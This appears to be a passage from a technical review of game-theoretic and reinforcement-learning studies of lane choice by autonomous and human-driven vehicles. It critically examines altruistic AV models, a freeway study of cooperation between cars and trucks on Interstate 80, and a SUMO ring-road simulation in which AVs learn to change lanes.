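p₁ = (K_b + B_b − B_s) / (K_s + K_b)

p₂ = (2K_b + B_b − B_s − E) / (2(K_s + K_b))

E is the rate at which the cost to the rest of the traffic rises with x, so it is negative if the rest of the traffic gains. In the study's numerical example the points lie near 0.6 and 0.7, so most of the vehicles with a choice must be altruistic AVs before anything improves. Wang and colleagues attribute the flat phase to human drivers exploiting the altruists. But nobody gains or loses in that phase, because every through vehicle from lane 1 has the same cost as it had without any AVs.

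The altruistic choice depends on the traffic. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (Li, Brown and Horowitz, 2021) models a road with an on-ramp and no off-ramp, where too few selfish drivers move over and altruists should bypass. The transition points are again high, about 0.54 and 0.60 with the coefficients in the paper's example. Bypassing can also be the altruistic choice under the weaving-ramp formulas. If 60 per cent of the other traffic is entering and the rest is evenly divided, then at the selfish equilibrium 49 per cent stay, but only 45 per cent should. The theorem about p₁ and p₂ doesn't cover such cases, and an AV programmed to always stay would make them worse.

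An AV can also be too altruistic if it misjudges the harm it causes. Li, Brown and Horowitz derive the weight on others' delay that minimises the worst case. For their example on-ramp, if the AV's estimate is off by a factor between e_L and e_U, the best weight is 1/√(e_L e_U). An AV whose estimate could be anything from correct to four times too high should apply half the normal weight.

### Who pays for the improvement

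The table applies the formulas to the earlier example at an AV share of exactly p₂, when all the AVs stay and all of lane 1's HVs bypass.

| Group | Cost in the selfish equilibrium | Cost at the optimum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVs that stay in lane 1 | 1.71 | 1.84 | +7.5% |
| HVs that move to lane 2 | 1.71 | 1.44 | −15.7% |
| Through vehicles in lane 2 | 1.45 | 1.24 | −14.5% |
| Entering vehicles | 1.71 | 1.84 | +7.5% |
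| Exiting vehicles | 1.96 | 2.04 | +3.7% |

The total falls by only 0.9 per cent, which is much less than the amount redistributed. Some AV passengers are worse off, as are some drivers joining or leaving the highway, who were not consulted. The optimum is therefore not a Pareto improvement. The selfish equilibrium is already Pareto-efficient in this model, because travellers in lane 1 are worse off if more vehicles stay and those in lane 2 are worse off if fewer stay.

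Wang and colleagues find that the AVs' own cost starts to fall once their share passes p₂, because some of them may then use lane 2. In the example, it never falls as low as in the selfish equilibrium. Even if every through vehicle in lane 1 is an AV, their average cost is still 1.5 per cent higher.

### Partly altruistic fleets

The study's second design has no controller, and each AV minimises its own effective cost. A large fleet with a common angle settles on a share of stayers that is a weighted average of the selfish share (weight cos θ) and the optimal share (weight 2 sin θ). At 45 degrees, that is two thirds of the way to the optimum. Because the total cost is quadratic in x, stopping a third short forfeits only a ninth of the possible gain, so by the formulas of Wang and colleagues the fleet achieves eight ninths of what full altruism would. They nevertheless stress that partial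 altruism leaves a noticeable gap.

Mixing angles has more effect on when the total cost begins to fall. In one comparison, the fall began at an AV share of about 0.75 with several types of vehicle, compared with 0.65 with a single type of each class. With four types of AV, the cost fell in steps. The most altruistic AVs stay first. Once all the HVs have moved over, the least altruistic AVs begin to offset any further stayers, as the HVs did earlier, and the cost levels off again.

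### Vehicles that adjust one at a time

Like the bargaining model, these equations do not show whether separate vehicles would reach the equilibrium. Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, simulated 1,000 vehicles, each with its own probability π of staying. After every round a vehicle updates it:

π ← π + ηπ(1 − π)(J̃_bypass − J̃_stay)

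If a vehicle stays half the time and its cost of bypassing is 0.4 higher than its cost of staying, a step size η of 0.08 raises its probability of staying from 0.5 to 0.508. Human-driven vehicles (HVs) use the same rule with θ = 0, so the simulated humans adapt too.

With HVs only, the agent-based model, the equations and a separate SUMO simulation agreed within 1 to 2 per cent. With AVs added, the agent-based model reproduced the flat phase, the decline and the floor. It is better evidence for mixed traffic than the accompanying convergence proof, which assumes that all vehicles keep similar probabilities of staying and replaces their separate incentives with an average. That assumption fails in the flat phase, when the AVs all stay while many HVs leave. Setting the average incentive to zero gives no flat phase. It implies that with half the vehicles fully altruistic, lane choice would already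 be two thirds of the way to the optimum.

Paul and colleagues also tested conditions that the equations leave out. When estimates of the traffic mix were noisy, the improvement came at higher AV shares, but the eventual minimum did not change. After a sudden change in traffic, fleets with an AV share of at least 70 per cent settled within a few steps, while those at 40 to 50 per cent took 30 to 40 steps. AVs that pooled their observations coped better with noise but could take hundreds of steps to recover from such a change, unless they gradually discounted old data. Costs were most unequal when the whole fleet was fully altruistic, but even then the Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) was very low, at 0.014, compared with 0.009 for mixed fleets.

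### A better equilibrium or different motives

Unlike the road-share game, the weaving ramp has only one selfish equilibrium, so lowering the total delay requires changing the objectives of some vehicles rather than moving to a better equilibrium. Headways produce the gain in the road-share game but not at the weaving ramp, where costs depend on how many vehicles are in each lane and not on their class.

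Some real lane changes seem to be social dilemmas. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, estimated payoffs from 7,636 lane changes in data recorded by Waymo's vehicles. They found a social dilemma for the vehicle changing lanes in about 4 per cent of cases, and for the vehicle behind it in about 11 per cent. Most were either Stag Hunts, in which cooperating is best if the other driver also cooperates, or Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which not cooperating is better whatever the other driver does. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it requires different motives or payoffs. Chung and colleagues present these results mainly as a demonstration of their method, because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

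Moving traffic to a better selfish equilibrium can also be combined with making AVs altruistic. Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches for route choice in *Altruistic Autonomy*. On two parallel roads, moving from a congested selfish equilibrium to the best selfish one cut total delay by more than half, and altruistic AVs then halved it again. On four roads, the better equilibrium cut delay by 69 per cent, and altruism cut the remaining delay by only 16 to 18 per cent. They did not establish how traffic would move from one equilibrium to another.

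### What each approach asks of a manufacturer

A manufacturer relying on a better equilibrium can sell self-interested cars, but it may still have to limit how much of the road they take up. That limit is only worthwhile if human drivers use the remaining space.

With altruistic AVs, passengers start to lose time at p₁, where the total delay also starts to fall. At p₂ in the example, an owner who switched a single car to selfish mode would cut its cost from 1.84 to 1.44, more than a fifth. If enough owners did so, the improvement would disappear. Those who gain could compensate those who lose, but this would take about five sixths of their gain. Bıyık and colleagues suggest cheaper rides for passengers who accept longer trips. Losses would also partly average out for people who sometimes travel in lane 2, though few would notice a total gain of 0.9 per cent.

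Surveys and field data give manufacturers little reason to build cars that weigh the cost to others. *Travelers compliance with social routing advice* estimates that travel time on a real road network would fall by 3.6 per cent if everyone followed advice to take detours that help others. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, a survey of hypothetical route choices, found that fewer people comply as the sacrifice grows. A similar conflict arises over crashes. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but people were less willing to buy such a car than to approve of it.

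## Evidence of cooperation between cars and trucks on a Californian freeway

The bargaining game does not show whether self-interested drivers reach the better equilibrium on a real road. In their 2024 paper on collective cooperativeness, Chen and colleagues looked for that equilibrium in recordings of human-driven cars and trucks on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They classed about one snapshot in seven as cooperative, but this result is based on very few trucks, and some of the published numbers contradict each other.

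### Cars and trucks as the two classes

The recordings date from 2005, long before AVs were common enough to study in ordinary traffic, so the study used cars and trucks as its two classes instead. They suit the game fairly well because each class has its own relation between speed and density, drivers of both want to get ahead, and the room they leave can depend on whether a car or a truck is in front. In the formulas, cars are class 1 and trucks are class 2.

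AVs are supposed to save space by following each other closely, whereas the truck drivers on Interstate 80 left more room behind trucks than behind cars. Cooperation between cars and trucks would show that self-interested drivers can reach a separated equilibrium, but AVs and human drivers would have to reach one for a different reason.

The data come from the Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM) of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). According to FHWA's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven cameras on a 30-storey building filmed about 500 metres of the eastbound freeway on 13 April 2005. Software extracted every vehicle's position at intervals of a tenth of a second. The recordings cover 45 minutes in three periods between 4:00 and 5:30 p.m., from the build-up of congestion to full congestion.

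Chen and colleagues used only lanes 2 to 4 of the freeway's six lanes. Lane 1 was reserved for vehicles with several occupants. Lanes 5 and 6 carried traffic entering and leaving the freeway, and Californian law also confines trucks with three or more axles to the right-hand lanes. In the middle lanes, drivers had little reason other than speed to prefer one lane to another, as the game assumes. This choice also excluded most of the heavy trucks, which the law had already separated from the cars, and only 1.85 per cent of the vehicles in lanes 2 to 4 were trucks.

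### From trajectories to a predicted mixed speed

To find out how much room each kind of driver left, Chen and colleagues next selected cases in which one vehicle followed another in the same lane for at least 60 seconds. They cut 10 seconds from each end, excluded accelerations and decelerations above 1 metre per second squared, and removed obvious tracking errors by hand. This left 1,907 pairs, involving 1,401 cars and 39 trucks. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) counts 5,648 trajectories in the full dataset.

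The inverse of the spacing in a pair is the density that the follower experiences. For trucks behind trucks, Chen and colleagues fitted an exponential curve, with speed in miles per hour (mph) and density ρ in vehicles per mile:

g(ρ) = 42.55 · exp(−ρ/41.74)

At 50 trucks per mile, for example, the curve gives 12.8 mph. The curve for cars behind cars is S-shaped with five parameters, and falls from about 72 mph on an empty road towards a floor of 7.93 mph.

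They then scaled these curves to obtain those for the two mixed pairs. The scaling parameter for cars behind trucks is 0.45, so at any given speed a car takes up 2.2 times (1/0.45) as much lane behind a truck as behind another car. For trucks behind cars the parameter is 2.60, so a truck takes up only 38 per cent as much lane behind a car as behind another truck. Chen and colleagues suggest that truck drivers follow cars closely because they sit higher and can see farther ahead.

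The last column of the table applies the curves and parameters to traffic at 13 mph, where the spacing between cars is close to the study's overall average of 14.8 metres.

| Follower and leader | Pairs | Position records | Length of lane at 13 mph (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind car | 1,830 | 938,571 | 14.7 |
| Car behind truck | 35 | 21,558 | 32.4 |
| Truck behind car | 39 | 4,012 | 12.5 |
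| Truck behind truck | 3 | 1,297 | 32.5 |

Part of the contrast may come from how spacing is measured rather than from caution. NGSIM records the position of each vehicle's front, so if the spacings run from front to front, the distance behind a truck includes the truck's length. Vehicle lengths cancel out of the surplus, so this affects only the interpretation of the scaling parameters. The records for trucks behind cars are also oddly short, averaging about 10 seconds per pair when every pair should have at least 40 seconds left after trimming. The limit on acceleration may have removed most of the data for these pairs.

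With the curves in place, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of the road every 0.5 seconds. For each one they counted the cars and trucks per mile of lane, calculated the speed u\* at which that traffic would move if it were fully mixed, and compared it with the actual mean speeds of the cars and the trucks. The rule for classifying a snapshot is:

- separated, and therefore cooperative, if both classes move at least as fast as u\* and at least one moves faster
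- mixed, if both classes move at exactly u\*
- not in equilibrium otherwise.

In the theory, this test is equivalent to checking the minimum road shares, and it is more practical because it uses measured speeds. But measured speeds almost never match a prediction exactly, so the study must have allowed some tolerance to find any mixed snapshots, although the published rule doesn't include one. A wider tolerance would move snapshots from the cooperative category to the mixed one.

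### Results from the snapshots

Traffic passed the test for cooperation in 13.83 per cent of the snapshots. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the probability of cooperation on this stretch of freeway, even when it is partly or fully congested. The calculated surplus was positive at every density they observed, averaging 0.15 in cooperative snapshots and 0.11 in mixed ones. It was larger at lower densities, where cooperative snapshots were also more common. They conclude that traffic separates only when the surplus is large enough.

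The data do not fully support that conclusion, because nobody measured the surplus. Once the curves are fixed, the surplus depends only on the densities of cars and trucks, so the finding that cooperation is more likely when the surplus is larger may mean little more than that it is more likely in lighter traffic. The car curve also creates part of this pattern. It never falls below 7.93 mph, so the predicted mixed speed cannot either, and any snapshot in which the cars average less than that automatically fails the test.

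The figure of 0.11 is hard to reconcile with the model. Chen and colleagues describe these mixed snapshots as Pareto-efficient, but they also prove that a mixed state passes the speed test for efficiency exactly when it has no surplus, so snapshots that pass the test should not have one.

Lane changes were most frequent in cooperative snapshots and least frequent in those without an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues conjecture that active lane-changing helps drivers use the width of the road more efficiently. Efficient use of the road could instead lead to more lane changes, or light traffic could produce both, since it gives drivers room to change lanes. Chen and colleagues report highly significant differences in lane-change frequency, but they counted lane changes over one-minute intervals, and there are only 45 of those in 45 minutes. A test that counts every half-second snapshot as a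 separate observation would greatly overstate the evidence.

The paper also converts the surplus into a capacity gain of 330 vehicles an hour per lane, which is 15 per cent of an assumed 2,200. No one observed this gain. According to FHWA's *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume VI*, the freeway carried only 1,141 vehicles an hour per lane in the last of the three periods, because a bottleneck downstream held the traffic back. Saving space upstream of a bottleneck shortens the queue but does not let more vehicles through.

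### How cars and trucks divided the gain

For the cooperative snapshots, Chen and colleagues also estimated the surplus split factor λ. They chose the value that brought the model's speeds closest to the measured ones, weighting cars and trucks equally. This value was 0.81, so cars received 81 per cent of the surplus and trucks 19 per cent.

Cars greatly outnumbered trucks, so the study adjusts for numbers by dividing each class's fraction of the surplus by its fraction of the traffic:

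λ̃₁ = λ/P₁ and λ̃₂ = (1 − λ)/P₂

A value of 1 means that a class gets its proportional share. P₁ and P₂ count each truck as 1.5 cars, which makes trucks 4 per cent of the traffic. Cars score 0.84 and trucks 4.82, so trucks got almost five times their proportional share. Chen and colleagues attribute this to trucks' size and weight, and possibly to their longer headways. The study's equity measure is the difference between the two scores, 3.98, where 0 would be perfectly equal.

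The truck figure has such a small denominator that a change of only 0.01 in λ moves it by 0.25, and at a λ of 0.96 the split would be equal. The fit that produced λ had a mean error of 2.32 mph for cars and 1.45 mph for trucks. Ten rounds of cross-validation gave nearly the same λ each time, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model may transfer to other roads. But snapshots half a second apart show almost the same traffic, so agreement between subsets of them is weak evidence that the model would work on a different freeway. A λ between 0 and 1 also does not confirm that both classes benefited, because the study estimated λ only from snapshots it had selected for having both classes at least as fast as predicted.

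The fit worsens faster when λ rises above 0.81 than when it falls below it. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that car drivers tolerate a smaller share of the gain. A simpler explanation is that trucks occupy so little of the road that losing one per cent of its width would slow them far more than it would slow cars, and the predicted truck speeds would soon be badly wrong.

### The surplus that the fitted curves imply

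The paper does not check the surplus of 0.15, but the published parameters make this possible. If 39 vehicles out of 1,440 are trucks and the order is random, 2.7 per cent of cars follow a truck and take up 2.2 times the usual length of lane. Mixing then makes the cars take up 3.3 per cent more road in total. Even if the trucks needed no road of their own, separating the classes would free only 3.2 per cent of the width. A surplus of 15 per cent would require about one vehicle in seven to be a truck.

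Trucks need more road behind other trucks than behind cars. At 13 mph, a car behind a truck and a truck behind a car together take up about 45 metres. If the car followed a car and the truck followed a truck, they would take up about 47 metres. Separating cars from trucks would therefore take up more space, so the surplus would be negative and mixing would be the only equilibrium. The same is true at every speed the two curves cover, whatever the proportion of trucks.

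This result contradicts the positive surplus that Chen and colleagues report at all densities. Either their calculation departed from the published formulas or some of the published numbers are wrong. The sign of the surplus depends on the spacing between trucks, which comes from only three pairs, so the result does not prove that separating cars and trucks would waste space on Interstate 80. If trucks had followed each other 3 metres more closely, the surplus would have been slightly positive, but still far below 15 per cent.

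An error in the gap behind trucks would also distort the rest of the analysis. If the drivers of the 35 cars recorded behind trucks happened to be unusually cautious, the model would predict too low a speed for mixed traffic, and the calculated surplus would be too large. Both classes would exceed the predicted speed more often, so more snapshots would count as cooperative.

### A threshold within the margin of error

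The fitted curves miss the speeds of individual vehicles by an average of 4.2 mph for cars behind cars, 4.6 mph for cars behind trucks and 6.5 mph for trucks behind cars. These errors are large compared with the average speed of about 11 mph implied by FHWA's totals for the last period. Averaging over dozens of cars cancels much of the random error in their speed, but it cannot correct a curve that is too low at a given density.

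At 11 mph a vehicle takes about 95 seconds to cross the section, so if 39 trucks passed in 45 minutes, only one or two were in view at a time. The "mean speed of the trucks" in a snapshot is therefore often the speed of a single truck. Each truck also appears in about 190 snapshots, so counting snapshots overstates the amount of evidence. If the 13.83 per cent refers to the full 45 minutes, it amounts to 6.2 minutes, about as long as four trucks take to cross one after another.

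Chance alone could produce a figure of 13.83 per cent, so it is not by itself evidence of cooperation. Chen and colleagues fitted the curves by minimising the total absolute error, which tends to leave about half of the observations above each curve. If each class's speed is also above the predicted mixed speed about half the time, and the errors for cars and trucks are independent, both classes will exceed it in about a quarter of snapshots without any cooperation. This benchmark is rough, because some near misses count as mixed and the errors may be related, but 13.83 per cent is well below it.

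The gain to be detected is also about as large as the errors. Suppose mixed traffic moves at 11 mph and trucks need 5 per cent of the road. On the fitted curve, giving cars 81 per cent of a 15 per cent surplus would raise their speed to about 13 mph. With a 3 per cent surplus, they would gain less than half a mile per hour.

Lane positions would have provided a more direct test. The recordings show which lane each vehicle was in, but the rule for cooperation uses only speeds, so a snapshot can count as separated even if the trucks are scattered among the cars. There is a slight hint of clustering in the pair counts, where three of the 42 trucks recorded as followers were behind another truck, compared with about one expected in random order. That difference could easily be chance, and pairs of trucks would not show that trucks had a lane to themselves.

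### Errors in the recordings

A test that depends on differences of one or two miles per hour needs accurate speeds, and NGSIM's speeds are well known to contain errors. The 2008 study of NGSIM trajectories found that small errors in position become much larger when researchers convert positions into speeds and accelerations. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which presents drone recordings of German highways, rules out using the raw NGSIM trajectories because they contain collisions that never happened and physically impossible movements.

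Chen and colleagues dealt with such faults by filtering the data and inspecting the trajectories of each pair, but that may not have been enough. In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, Coifman and Li (2017) concluded that cleaning the published data alone could not correct the errors, and that researchers would have to go back to the video.

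Coifman and Li did this for the first of the three periods, tracking the vehicles by hand. As they report in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (2024), the views of neighbouring cameras overlapped slightly, and the original software counted the overlap twice. Vehicles therefore appear to speed up when they pass from one camera to the next. The scale also differed between cameras by up to about 5 per cent. A class average over many cars largely hides the false peaks in speed. However, a lone truck crossing a camera boundary would briefly seem to accelerate, which could raise its apparent speed above the predicted mixed speed.

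The new tracking also added 472 vehicles to the original 2,034. NGSIM had left out the added vehicles because they were already on the section when the recording began or still on it when the recording ended. Without them, the density near the start and end of the period is too low and the predicted mixed speed is too high, which would make cooperation harder to detect.

The published trajectories are especially unreliable in stop-and-go traffic, which makes up much of the recording. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compared them with the Interstate 80 video and found errors at almost every shockwave, the moving boundary at which vehicles brake or start again. It also found trajectories that drifted away from their vehicles, and one vehicle that was given another's identity after changing lanes. An identity error matters if it labels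 a car as a truck, because so few trucks are in view that one wrong label can change the result of a snapshot.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings cover mainly congested traffic and that other public datasets have similar gaps. They present the case study as a demonstration of their method but also conclude that it confirms the existence of cooperation. No other group appears to have repeated the analysis. The trajectories that Coifman and Li re-extracted would be good data for a first attempt, because they cover the period before congestion peaked, when the separated state should have been easiest to find. A longer recording with many more trucks would be even better.

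## A simulation in which self-interested vehicles learn to change lanes

One weakness of the freeway study is that it had to estimate headways from a few dozen trucks. In a simulation, researchers can choose the headways. Chen and colleagues (2025) let simulated AVs learn when to change lanes and compared the result with the same traffic without learning. They conclude that traffic reached collective rationality in all twelve conditions they tried. However, the speed changes behind this conclusion are small, and in some conditions the AVs that learned were slower than those that did not.

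### The road and its vehicles

The road is a three-lane ring 1,000 metres long, built in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO. No vehicles enter or leave, so the overall density stays fixed and none change lanes to reach an exit. Chen and colleagues used densities of 25, 40, 55 and 70 vehicles per mile of lane (roughly 15, 25, 34 and 43 per kilometre), each with AV shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The ring therefore held about 47 to 130 vehicles, including 12 to 98 AVs. They left out fully congested traffic because a separated equilibrium is unlikely there under the bargaining model.

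All vehicles are 5 metres long and have the same limits on acceleration and braking, but their top speeds vary. Each HV has a random top speed between 17.5 and 25 metres per second, and each AV has one between 21 and 30, so the average AV can go about 4 metres per second faster than the average HV. The minimum headways are the same as in the worked example, so only the AVs have type sensitivity, of a quarter of a second.

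Both classes follow the vehicle ahead using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. HVs change lanes according to LC2013, a fixed rule built into SUMO. In the Eclipse SUMO source code, this rule has separate parameters for strategic changes (those needed to follow a route), cooperation, gaining speed and keeping right, so the simulated humans do not change lanes only to go faster.

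In the baseline, AVs also use LC2013 but keep their short headways and high top speeds. Apart from chance, any difference from the baseline therefore comes from how the AVs change lanes.

### How the AVs learn

At each step an AV observes its own position, speed and lane, along with the position, speed, lane and class of every vehicle within 100 metres. At the highest density, that is about 26 neighbours. The AV then moves left, moves right or stays in its lane, and receives the reward:

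R = w_speed · u − w_change · I

Here u is the AV's own speed, and I is 1 if it has just changed lanes and 0 otherwise. The paper does not state the weights w_speed and w_change.

The AVs use a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes 200 numbers describing the state and outputs an estimated Q-value for each of the three actions. It has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units.

Training moves the output for the chosen action towards the same target as in ordinary Q-learning. This also changes the outputs for similar states, which is how an AV can handle traffic it has never encountered.

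The network stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive steps are too alike to be useful on their own. To explore, an AV sometimes acts at random. The probability of a random action starts at 1 and falls with each training episode:

ε = 0.01 + 0.99 · exp(−episode/300)

That gives 37 per cent after 300 episodes and less than 2 per cent after 1,500. Chen and colleagues trained for 2,000 episodes in each of the twelve conditions, and the rewards levelled off after about 1,500. They then ran each trained model ten times, for 1,200 seconds per run, with a new random seed each time.

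### Small changes in speed and larger ones in flow

The average speed of the HVs was never more than 1 per cent below the baseline, a loss of at most 0.15 mph. The AVs lost more speed, and all twelve conditions pass the study's test only if it allows either class to be up to 4 per cent slower than in the baseline, which Chen and colleagues equate to at most 1.5 mph. An earlier project page, NCST's *Shaping Automated Vehicle Behaviors in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, reported preliminary results with higher speeds for both classes.

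Peak flow rose at every AV share. The table compares the increases with those the assumed headways would allow if the classes separated completely. The last column, which does not come from the paper, is calculated with the spacing rule of the worked example at 20 metres per second.

| AV share | Simulated rise in peak flow (vehicles per hour per lane) | Rise from complete separation |
|---|---|---|
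| 25% | 90 | 55 |
| 50% | 130 | 85 |
| 75% | 98 | 75 |

The pattern fits the bargaining model. Separation saves a quarter of a second for each AV that would otherwise follow an HV. If vehicles are in random order, AVs following HVs make up a quarter of all vehicles when the AV share is 50 per cent, and three sixteenths when it is 25 or 75 per cent. The gain should therefore be greatest at intermediate AV shares, as it was in the simulation.

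The gain is larger than complete separation could produce, even though the two classes still shared a lane at the end of the run that the paper illustrates, so something other than shorter headways probably contributed. The AVs changed lanes less often than in the baseline, which would disturb traffic less. The difference in top speeds could also matter, because fast AVs gain by getting out from behind slow HVs, whatever headways they keep. This would be Daganzo's reason for rabbits and slugs to separate, and it would not require a cooperation surplus. Giving both classes the same range of top speeds would show how much of the gain comes from the speed difference.

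Measurement error could also explain the reported gains in flow. Chen and colleagues measured flow over blocks of 250 metres and 8 seconds. A vehicle at 18 metres per second covers 144 metres in that time, so one extra vehicle in a block raises the measured flow by about 86 vehicles per hour per lane. If the peaks are the highest values among individual blocks, the gains amount to one or two extra vehicles per block. Speed and flow fell below the baseline at some combinations of density, and Chen and colleagues attributed this to uncertainty in both simulations.

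### Steady traffic as a test for equilibrium

Chen and colleagues treat traffic as having reached a Nash equilibrium when speeds and spacings have been steady for at least 20 seconds. They count traffic as steady if, after rescaling both quantities to an average of 1, the variation in speed stays below 0.2 and the variation in spacing below 0.35. The paper gives these limits in metres per second and metres, but after the rescaling they must be fractions of the average. They take their data from a 600-second window after traffic reaches equilibrium.

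Traffic can pass the speed test even if no vehicle has chosen well. If the ring were nearly empty, half the vehicles were AVs and every vehicle drove at its own top speed, the standard deviation of speeds would be about 14 per cent of the average. AVs that never changed lanes could also settle into steady traffic, even if the next lane was faster.

A test for equilibrium has to look at what a player could gain by deviating. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for learning in games, defines a player's incentive to deviate as the payoff of its best response to the others' policies minus the payoff of its current policy:

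δᵢ = uᵢ(best response of i, policies of the others) − uᵢ(current policies)

At a Nash equilibrium this is zero for every player. An approximate equilibrium allows each player an incentive of up to some small ε.

*Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes how to estimate a player's incentive to change its policy in games too large to solve exactly. The researcher fixes the policies of all players but one, which turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem, and trains that player against the rest. On the ring road, this would mean fixing the network for every AV except one, which would keep learning. If its average speed rose from 17.0 to 17.4 metres per second, with no more lane changes than before, the traffic would not have been in equilibrium. Failing to find an improvement would be weaker evidence for equilibrium than a gain would be against it, since the AV might have missed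 a better policy.

Chen and colleagues report no such test, and the flat reward curves cannot replace it. They also repeatedly multiplied the learning rate by 0.99 during training. If they did so once per episode, the rate would have dropped below a thousandth of its starting value after 700 episodes, and the curves would have flattened whether or not the AVs had found their best policy.

They also do not report repeating the training. The ten evaluation runs vary the traffic but use the same trained network, so they cannot show whether retraining would lead to the same state. This matters in a game with several equilibria. *NashDreamer* (2026), a study of learning in zero-sum games, reports its measure of deviation separately for each training seed.

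The HVs also pose a difficulty because they follow LC2013, which is a fixed rule and not a best response to the AVs. A human driver on the ring might gain by changing lanes differently, but the HVs in the simulation cannot adapt. The steady state is therefore at most an equilibrium among the AVs.

### A tolerance as wide as the expected gain

The study's test for Pareto efficiency checks only whether either class is slower than in the baseline. Chen and colleagues add a tolerance because some vehicles never settle and random variation makes the state of traffic hard to measure. They attribute the AVs' lost speed to a slight heterogeneity that the learned control introduces on a closed ring, and consider it an acceptable trade-off.

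These are two different explanations. If the shortfall is random, averaging over ten runs should shrink it, and a confidence interval would show whether it differs from zero. If the learned control causes it, then learning has made the AVs slower, and a tolerance hides the result the test is supposed to detect.

The tolerance is also about as large as the effect being tested. One of the twelve conditions, with 34 vehicles per kilometre of lane and half of them AVs, matches the worked example, in which complete separation made the HVs roughly 5 per cent faster and the AVs roughly 4 per cent faster. With a tolerance of 4 per cent, a condition would pass even if the AVs lost as much speed as they should gain in theory. It would also pass if both classes were 4 per cent slower than before, the opposite of a Pareto improvement.

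The HV result is more encouraging. A loss of at most 1 per cent means the learning AVs did human drivers little or no harm on average in any condition, even though the AVs' reward does not include HV speed. This does not show that human drivers gained, and the average can hide losses for some of them, such as those with low top speeds.

A shorter version for a 2025 workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS, *Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems*, makes a bolder claim than the full paper. Its abstract reports that self-interested agents "consistently achieve CR [collective rationality] across diverse scenarios". The full paper's twelve conditions differ in density and AV share, but all use the same ring, headways and form of reward. A single ring road is a narrow test of the funding project's core hypothesis, which TRAC states as the idea that collective rationality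 can emerge "in broad scenarios".

### A charge for changing lanes

The speed term in the reward is self-interested, but the lane-change penalty is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues say the reward reflects the AV's goal of travelling fast "while also considering the external impacts of lane changes on the surrounding traffic", yet they describe the AVs as having no system-level objectives. A private owner might also want the penalty, because frequent lane changes are uncomfortable and carry some risk.

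By that reasoning, the penalty works like a toll, with a fixed charge standing in for the marginal cost that an AV's lane change imposes on others. It is cruder than the altruistic costs at the weaving ramp because it is the same whether the lane change delays ten vehicles or none. The penalty does not apply to HVs.

Suppose the speed weight is 1, the penalty is 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. A lane change that makes an AV permanently faster by 0.4 metres per second is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4, which is less than the penalty, so the AV stays in its lane. If the gain were 0.6 metres per second, the lane change would be worth 6 and the AV would make it. An AV rewarded for speed alone would change lanes in both cases. If the penalty were high enough, an AV would never change lanes.

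Readers therefore cannot judge how selfish the AVs are without knowing the weights. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their later study of language models, work of this kind relies on reward functions that the researchers specify. The penalty might also cause most of the increase in flow. Some lane changes help a driver very little but slow vehicles in the new lane, so preventing them could raise the flow even if the AVs learned nothing about where to drive.

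Two further runs would help to separate these explanations. The first would train the AVs without the penalty for harming others. If the gains remained, the penalty would not be their cause. The second would keep LC2013 for the AVs but use SUMO's parameters to make them change lanes for speed less readily. If that alone produced similar gains, learning would be unnecessary. It would also help to switch off LC2013's cooperative and keep-right motives for the baseline AVs. The learning AVs' reward includes neither motive, so the current comparison changes several things at once.

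### One network for the whole fleet

All the AVs in a condition use the same deep Q-network. Chen and colleagues assume that one company owns them all, so the AVs can share a network, which takes less computing power. At an AV share of 75 per cent, that company would run three quarters of the vehicles on the road.

The paper also calls the training decentralised, because each AV pursues its own reward with no external coordination. The workshop abstract describes the AVs as "distributedly trained". Researchers in this field use such terms loosely. For example, *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) calls the learners "fully independent" even though they all share one network.

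Researchers call this arrangement parameter sharing. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains that it can make training faster and more stable because every agent contributes experience to the same network, but that it also makes matching agents behave identically. With 98 AVs on the ring, each step of the simulation gives the network 98 experiences instead of one.

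AVs with identical policies can act differently because AVs in different places observe different traffic. However, two AVs in the same situation must choose the same way, even if their interests differ. For example, an AV that could reach 30 metres per second has more to gain from an empty lane than one limited to 21, but the network cannot directly distinguish them because the state does not include an AV's own top speed.

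Other driving simulators avoid this uniformity. In *Pictura* (2026), one policy controls every road user, but each receives an extra input that alters its behaviour. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) similarly varies the reward from agent to agent and confirms that the agents then behave differently.

Sharing may also affect how selfish the AVs are. An AV that learned alone would pull in if this saved it 5 seconds, even if it delayed each of ten vehicles behind it by 1 second. But if eight of those ten are AVs with the same policy, and they all pull in whenever they can, each AV gains 5 seconds from its own manoeuvre and loses 8, on average, to those of other AVs. A company choosing one policy for its fleet would therefore tell them not to pull in. The company would still ignore the 2 seconds lost by the HVs, so sharing can protect AVs from each other without giving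 human drivers the same protection.

It is not clear whether training a shared Q-network leads to the choices a company would make for its fleet or those an individual vehicle would make for itself. The update credits an action only with the later rewards of the AV that took it, which favours the individual's choices. But every update changes how the whole fleet drives, so those later rewards depend partly on the fleet's new behaviour.

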